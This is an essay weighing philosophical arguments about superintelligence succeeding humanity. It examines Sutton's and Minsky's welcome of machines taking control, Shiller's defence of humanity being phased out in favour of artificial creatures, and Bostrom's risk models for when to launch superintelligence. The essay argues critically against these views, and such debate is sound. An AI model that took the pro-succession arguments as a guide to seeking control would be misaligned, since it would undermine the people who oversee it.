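Popper had a personal reason to care about this. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, he recalls a demonstration in Vienna in 1919 at which the police shot several unarmed young workers. He was 16 and had briefly been a communist, and he felt partly responsible because Marxists wanted to intensify the class struggle to bring socialism sooner. An essay in The Great Ideas (2022) finds a "frightening moral danger" in the claim that science can prove the coming of socialism. People who believe this can excuse almost any harm done to bring about something they think has to come anyway. A developer who risks other people's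 lives because "superintelligence is coming regardless" has a similar excuse.

Others have looked to evolution rather than history for a guide to what is right. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, rejected this in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). He pointed out that the "fittest" are only the organisms best suited to their conditions, which on a much colder Earth might be lichens and microscopic algae. He thought that people make moral progress by resisting the struggle for existence rather than imitating it. If machines outcompeted us, they would be fitter than we are in Huxley's sense, but that would not make it good for them to replace us.

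Ten years later, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore criticised Herbert Spencer for linking good conduct with more evolved conduct. Moore argued that we can agree that something is more evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is better. If "better" meant "more evolved", this would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore admitted that Spencer wasn't consistent, since Spencer also judged conduct by the pleasure it produced, which would be a separate reason for calling it good. Philosophers still dispute how much Moore's test proves, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Still, anyone who thinks that what comes later is better has to explain why.

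### The Idle Argument

A different mistake is to conclude that if the outcome is inevitable, nothing we do can matter. The ancient Greeks called this the Idle Argument, and Cicero gives an example in *On Fate*. Either you are fated to recover from an illness or you are fated not to. Either way, calling a doctor won't change what happens, so there is no point in calling one.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this argument. He answered that Laius can't be fated to have a son whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Likewise, a patient may be fated to recover *by* calling the doctor. The mistake is in the words "whether or not", which imply that the effort plays no part in producing the result.

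If every AI engineer believed the Idle Argument and stopped working, superintelligence would not arrive. So if it is inevitable, that is partly because engineers will keep working on it. Likewise, if people are going to keep control of their machines, that may be because some people will have spent years learning how to make the machines safe.

Chrysippus's reply doesn't prove that any particular effort will help. Calling a doctor won't cure a disease that has no treatment, and banging drums doesn't end an eclipse. To know whether safety research or a treaty would make a difference, we need evidence about its effects, and calling the outcome "fated" doesn't give us any.

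Inevitability would still change what we can aim at. Chalmers asks how we can make a desirable outcome most likely and, if a singularity is inevitable, how we can make the world after it as good as possible. Suppose a woman rates a future without superintelligence at 60, one with superintelligence under human control at 80, and one with uncontrolled superintelligence at 0. She thinks careful development has a 50 per cent chance of keeping control and hasty development a 20 per cent chance. The expected value is then 40 for careful development and 16 for hasty development. Both are below 60, so she would rather prevent both. If she learns that she can't, she should support careful development. Her ratings haven't changed, and she can still think that a future without superintelligence would have been better.

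### Machines as our children

Moravec called the machines our offspring. He expected them eventually to go their own way while we faded away like aged parents, and he didn't find this sad. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky agreed. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he answered yes and added that they will be our children. He thought we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that we should make sure their struggle isn't wasted.

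Sutton argued in four steps that machines or augmented humans will end up in control, and he welcomes the change. He told Patel that we can choose to be proud of the machines as our offspring or horrified because they aren't us. In his view, people can have children without understanding how a mind works, but they will understand the minds they design and so can improve them. He counts the arrival of designed minds as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, like the formation of stars and the origin of life.

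John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such offspring could make the lives of people alive today more meaningful. Part of his case rests on the "collective afterlife", the continued existence of other people, or beings like them, after we die. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler had asked what would happen if everyone became infertile. Nobody would die any sooner, but many people would lose interest in curing cancer or writing novels, because they do such things partly for those who come later. If artificial offspring could read the novels, writing them might still be worthwhile.

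These are good reasons to care about machines that resemble us, but weaker reasons to let them take our place. Ordinary children outlive parents who were going to die anyway, and they don't prevent the neighbours from having children. Succession might also leave no room for the descendants of people who never wanted artificial ones. Choosing to be proud of the machines wouldn't make their lives good, and our pride would be a mistake if they felt nothing or spent a billion years on pointless calculations.

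### The case for replacing ourselves

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) assumes that people will be able to build artificial creatures with any mental traits they choose, including consciousness, and that leaving out human faults such as cruelty and ageing will be fairly easy. His argument doesn't require the machines to be our children.

He starts from the principle that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice affects which people are born. For example, if we keep burning coal, different couples will meet and have different children. The people who later suffer from the heat will owe their existence to our decision, but most of us still think burning the coal would be wrong.

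Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept a duty, or at least a strong reason, to benefit future generations greatly when doing so takes little sacrifice. When a choice determines who will exist, it doesn't make any particular person worse off. The objection to burning coal must therefore be that it leads to the worse of two possible futures, and the same objection applies to passing up a better one. He adds that most long-term policies do both harm and good, so if only the harm counted, we would have to reject nearly all of them.

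Shiller argues that humans use land, energy and materials that could support artificial creatures with much better lives. He concludes that "the good and decent thing" would be to let humanity die out and leave these resources to such creatures. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final one would have artificial creatures for company. He doesn't want to stop anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether we are obliged to replace ourselves.

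Shiller argues that it will probably be easier to design good lives from the beginning than to improve people with medicine, because evolution did not make our bodies easy to repair. He adds that improved humans would still need farmland. In reply to those who value humanity for the diversity it adds, he says that artificial creatures could be more diverse than we are, and that we could keep a few small human communities.

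This last concession makes extinction hard to justify. Suppose the Earth has 100 units of resources, a human needs one unit, and an artificial creature needs a tenth of a unit and is twice as well off. If a world of 100 humans has a total well-being of 100, a world of 1,000 artificial creatures has 2,000. If ten humans keep a tenth of the resources, the total is 1,810, so almost all of the gain remains. Someone who cared even a little about human survival could reasonably accept that loss. The loss would be smaller if machines could use resources that we can't, such as sunlight in deep space.

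The assumption about consciousness is more worrying. If the artificial creatures only behaved as if they were happy, humanity would have died out for nothing. Shiller rightly points out that this objection doesn't answer the moral question, since people might one day learn that such creatures are conscious. But that is also a reason to wait until they do, because nobody can reverse an extinction.

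Shiller acknowledges that a reader may take the conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is false. He suggests three possible objections: perhaps we can't create artificial minds, or can't know that we have; perhaps nothing can replace what is valuable in us; or perhaps we owe future generations very little.

### Whose side are we on?

Shiller compares our attachment to our own species to bias towards one's own sex or race. The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected that comparison in *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006. An employer who prefers white applicants usually invents another explanation, because "he's white" doesn't sound like a reason even to the employer. But people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason for rescuing someone, and others understand it. Williams thought we could care most about humans without claiming that they matter most to the universe,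 which in his view has no standpoint from which anything matters.

Williams imagined that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens come to Earth, study us carefully and conclude that things would go better if they removed us. He thought the right question to ask any humans who were persuaded would be which side they were on.

Shiller's proposal is gentler than the aliens', since nobody would remove anyone, but Williams's question still applies to a person who hopes for the end of humanity. The question works better as a defence of our attachment to humanity than as an objection to the aliens' calculation, since someone may refuse to help them out of loyalty and still admit that they are right about the total amount of well-being. Minsky could also answer that the machines *are* on our side. Parents are as loyal to an adopted child as to any other, and people might come to feel the same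 about machines brought up on human books and conversation.

Chalmers thinks that if nonhuman systems replaced all humans, this would plausibly be bad for us, but that there is a case for calling it good from a neutral standpoint, at least if more intelligent and complex lives are more valuable. That condition is hard to accept, because it implies that a brilliant person's life is worth more than the life of someone with a brain injury. Shiller avoids this implication by comparing how well lives go instead of how intelligent the creatures are. Chalmers also notes that self-interest favours machines made by copying or enhancing human brains, since these would share our basic values and might let some of us survive. He thinks that from the moral standpoint, one could prefer either these machines or a better species that someone designed.

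### What competition would leave

Even from a neutral standpoint, it matters what the machines would be like after many generations. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that competition might remove much of what makes life worth living. Music, humour, play and romance probably evolved because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, for example by showing off their health or skill. Minds that could copy themselves might not need them for this, and those that worked all the time could make more copies of themselves than those that stopped to play.

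A small difference in growth rate would be enough. Suppose two groups of artificial minds start out equal in size, but one works constantly and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends some of its time on music and grows by 9 per cent. After 500 years the musical minds would be only about 1 per cent of the total, although none of them had died and their number had grown every year. Bostrom also considered a worse outcome, in which successful minds hand over one task after another to specialised programs until nothing conscious remains.

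He argued that this could happen, not that it would, and that preventing it might take a single authority, which he calls a singleton, strong enough to restrain or tax the minds that work all the time. This is a particular problem for Sutton, who expects succession partly because nobody is in charge of the world. Unless the machines cooperate better than we do, nobody will be in charge of them either, and later generations may lose the qualities that made Sutton proud of the first. Shiller has a similar problem, since the people who choose the first creatures' traits can't be sure what those creatures' descendants will be like.

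### Who needs superintelligence?

In *Claims of Need* (1985), the philosopher David Wiggins distinguished two senses of "need". A burglar needs a crowbar to open a window, but that is no reason for anyone to give him one. A diabetic needs insulin in a stronger sense, because she will suffer serious harm without it in any realistic and acceptable course of events. Wiggins also thought we should ask how bad and how urgent the harm is, and whether a substitute would do, as a different brand of insulin might.

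Anyone who claims that we need superintelligence should therefore say who needs it and for what, and show that nothing less would do. Here are five such claims.

| Who is said to need it | For what end | Would something less serve? |
|---|---|---|
| A child with malaria | To survive | Yes, existing drugs usually would |
| A man with early Alzheimer's disease | To keep his memory | Possibly a drug that researchers find with narrower AI |
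| A healthy woman of 30 | To live for a thousand years | Nobody knows |
| A government | To avoid domination by a rival | Yes, if it can verify that the rival isn't building one |
| Humanity, according to Good | To survive | Possibly, if people can control other dangers themselves |

Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly because they don't get existing prevention or treatment. Superintelligence might make these cheaper or easier to deliver, but so might more money and better clinics. People eradicated smallpox by 1980 without AI, using a vaccine and careful tracking of outbreaks.

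Narrower AI also helps with diseases that nobody can yet cure. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers design drugs. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop a drug for a deadly lung disease that gave promising results in a small trial of 71 patients. Neither system has to be better than people at politics or persuasion, or pursue goals of its own.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter, makes a more general objection. It grants that human-level AI would have obvious uses, but finds little explanation of how a far greater intelligence would solve problems such as poverty and climate change. It argues that the most intelligent machine imaginable might need so much computing and time that its answers would come too late. A useful machine would have to concentrate on human problems and timescales, and so would be "of a lesser kind". Most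 of the chapter's evidence about what AI can't do dates from 2019 to 2024, and much of it no longer holds for recent models, but the question of how extra intelligence would end poverty still needs an answer.

Chalmers considered building AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. He thought such AI might be safer in responsible hands, but doubted that people could limit themselves to it in the long run, because someone would eventually build machines with goals, if only by copying a brain. So narrower AI might meet the medical need without preventing the development of the more dangerous kind.

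Narrower AI might also not be enough to end disease. Ageing contributes to many diseases at once, and we don't know whether people using narrower AI can learn to stop it. Those who say that only superintelligence can end disease may be right, but they haven't shown it yet.

### When would it be worth the risk?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that waiting is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist.

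He assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years. If launching it today has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, their life expectancy becomes (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the size of the gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

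People can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. In Bostrom's basic model the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly risk of dying from other causes is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, launching immediately is best. The table shows some results.

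| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk is down to 19 per cent, however high it was at first. At that point another year of safety work would save about as many lives as ordinary deaths would take in that year.

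Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then test the system itself. In most of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run comes too early to be such a pause. Its promised 14-day wait after training is closer to what Bostrom describes, but far shorter.

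Bostrom also accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer delay in launching superintelligence, if the treatment didn't itself require superintelligence. Suppose it raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 to 400 years. If the risk of launching is 50 per cent today and falls by 10 per cent a year, his formula then gives a delay of 32 years instead of 9, and a risk at launch of less than 2 per cent instead of 19. He doubts that medicine will improve so much just before superintelligence becomes possible, since new treatments need long trials, but he doesn't estimate the probability. If narrower AI has a good chance of producing such a treatment, working on that first could be better even for the people Bostrom has in mind.

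The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. If they cared only about their own lifespan, this would mean they thought living to 1,000 was at most about 1 per cent better than the life they expect. Bostrom discusses a similar view, that someone who has lived for about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from living longer. He replies that old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, and that a cure for ageing would change this. But people may also refuse the risk because they care about something besides their own lifespan, such as whether humanity has a future.

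Häggström also complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations. If what matters is humanity's survival, ordinary deaths are no longer a reason to hurry, since others are born. The danger in waiting is then the chance that some other catastrophe destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year (an invented figure), and the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the same reasoning gives a delay of about 38 years, which leaves a launch risk of about 1 per cent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised to find that it could be rational for humanity to take risks of a few per cent. He warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept higher risks.

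Bostrom agrees that his analysis is incomplete. He writes that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and according to a preface to the forum version, other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. Readers can easily overlook these qualifications. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, headed his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Häggström fears that people with that kind of influence will treat the paper as a guide to policy.

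Häggström also thinks Bostrom should have discussed consent. A heart patient decides about her own operation, but a few executives or officials could launch a superintelligence on behalf of eight billion people. Häggström wants the consent of a solid majority of humanity, but not of everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban.

Bostrom recognises that those eight billion people don't all have the same interests. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, then by his formula an immediate launch is best for someone with 8 years left to live, while a wait of almost 13 years is best for someone with 60. Two people who agree about every probability could therefore prefer different launch dates if each thought only of themselves.
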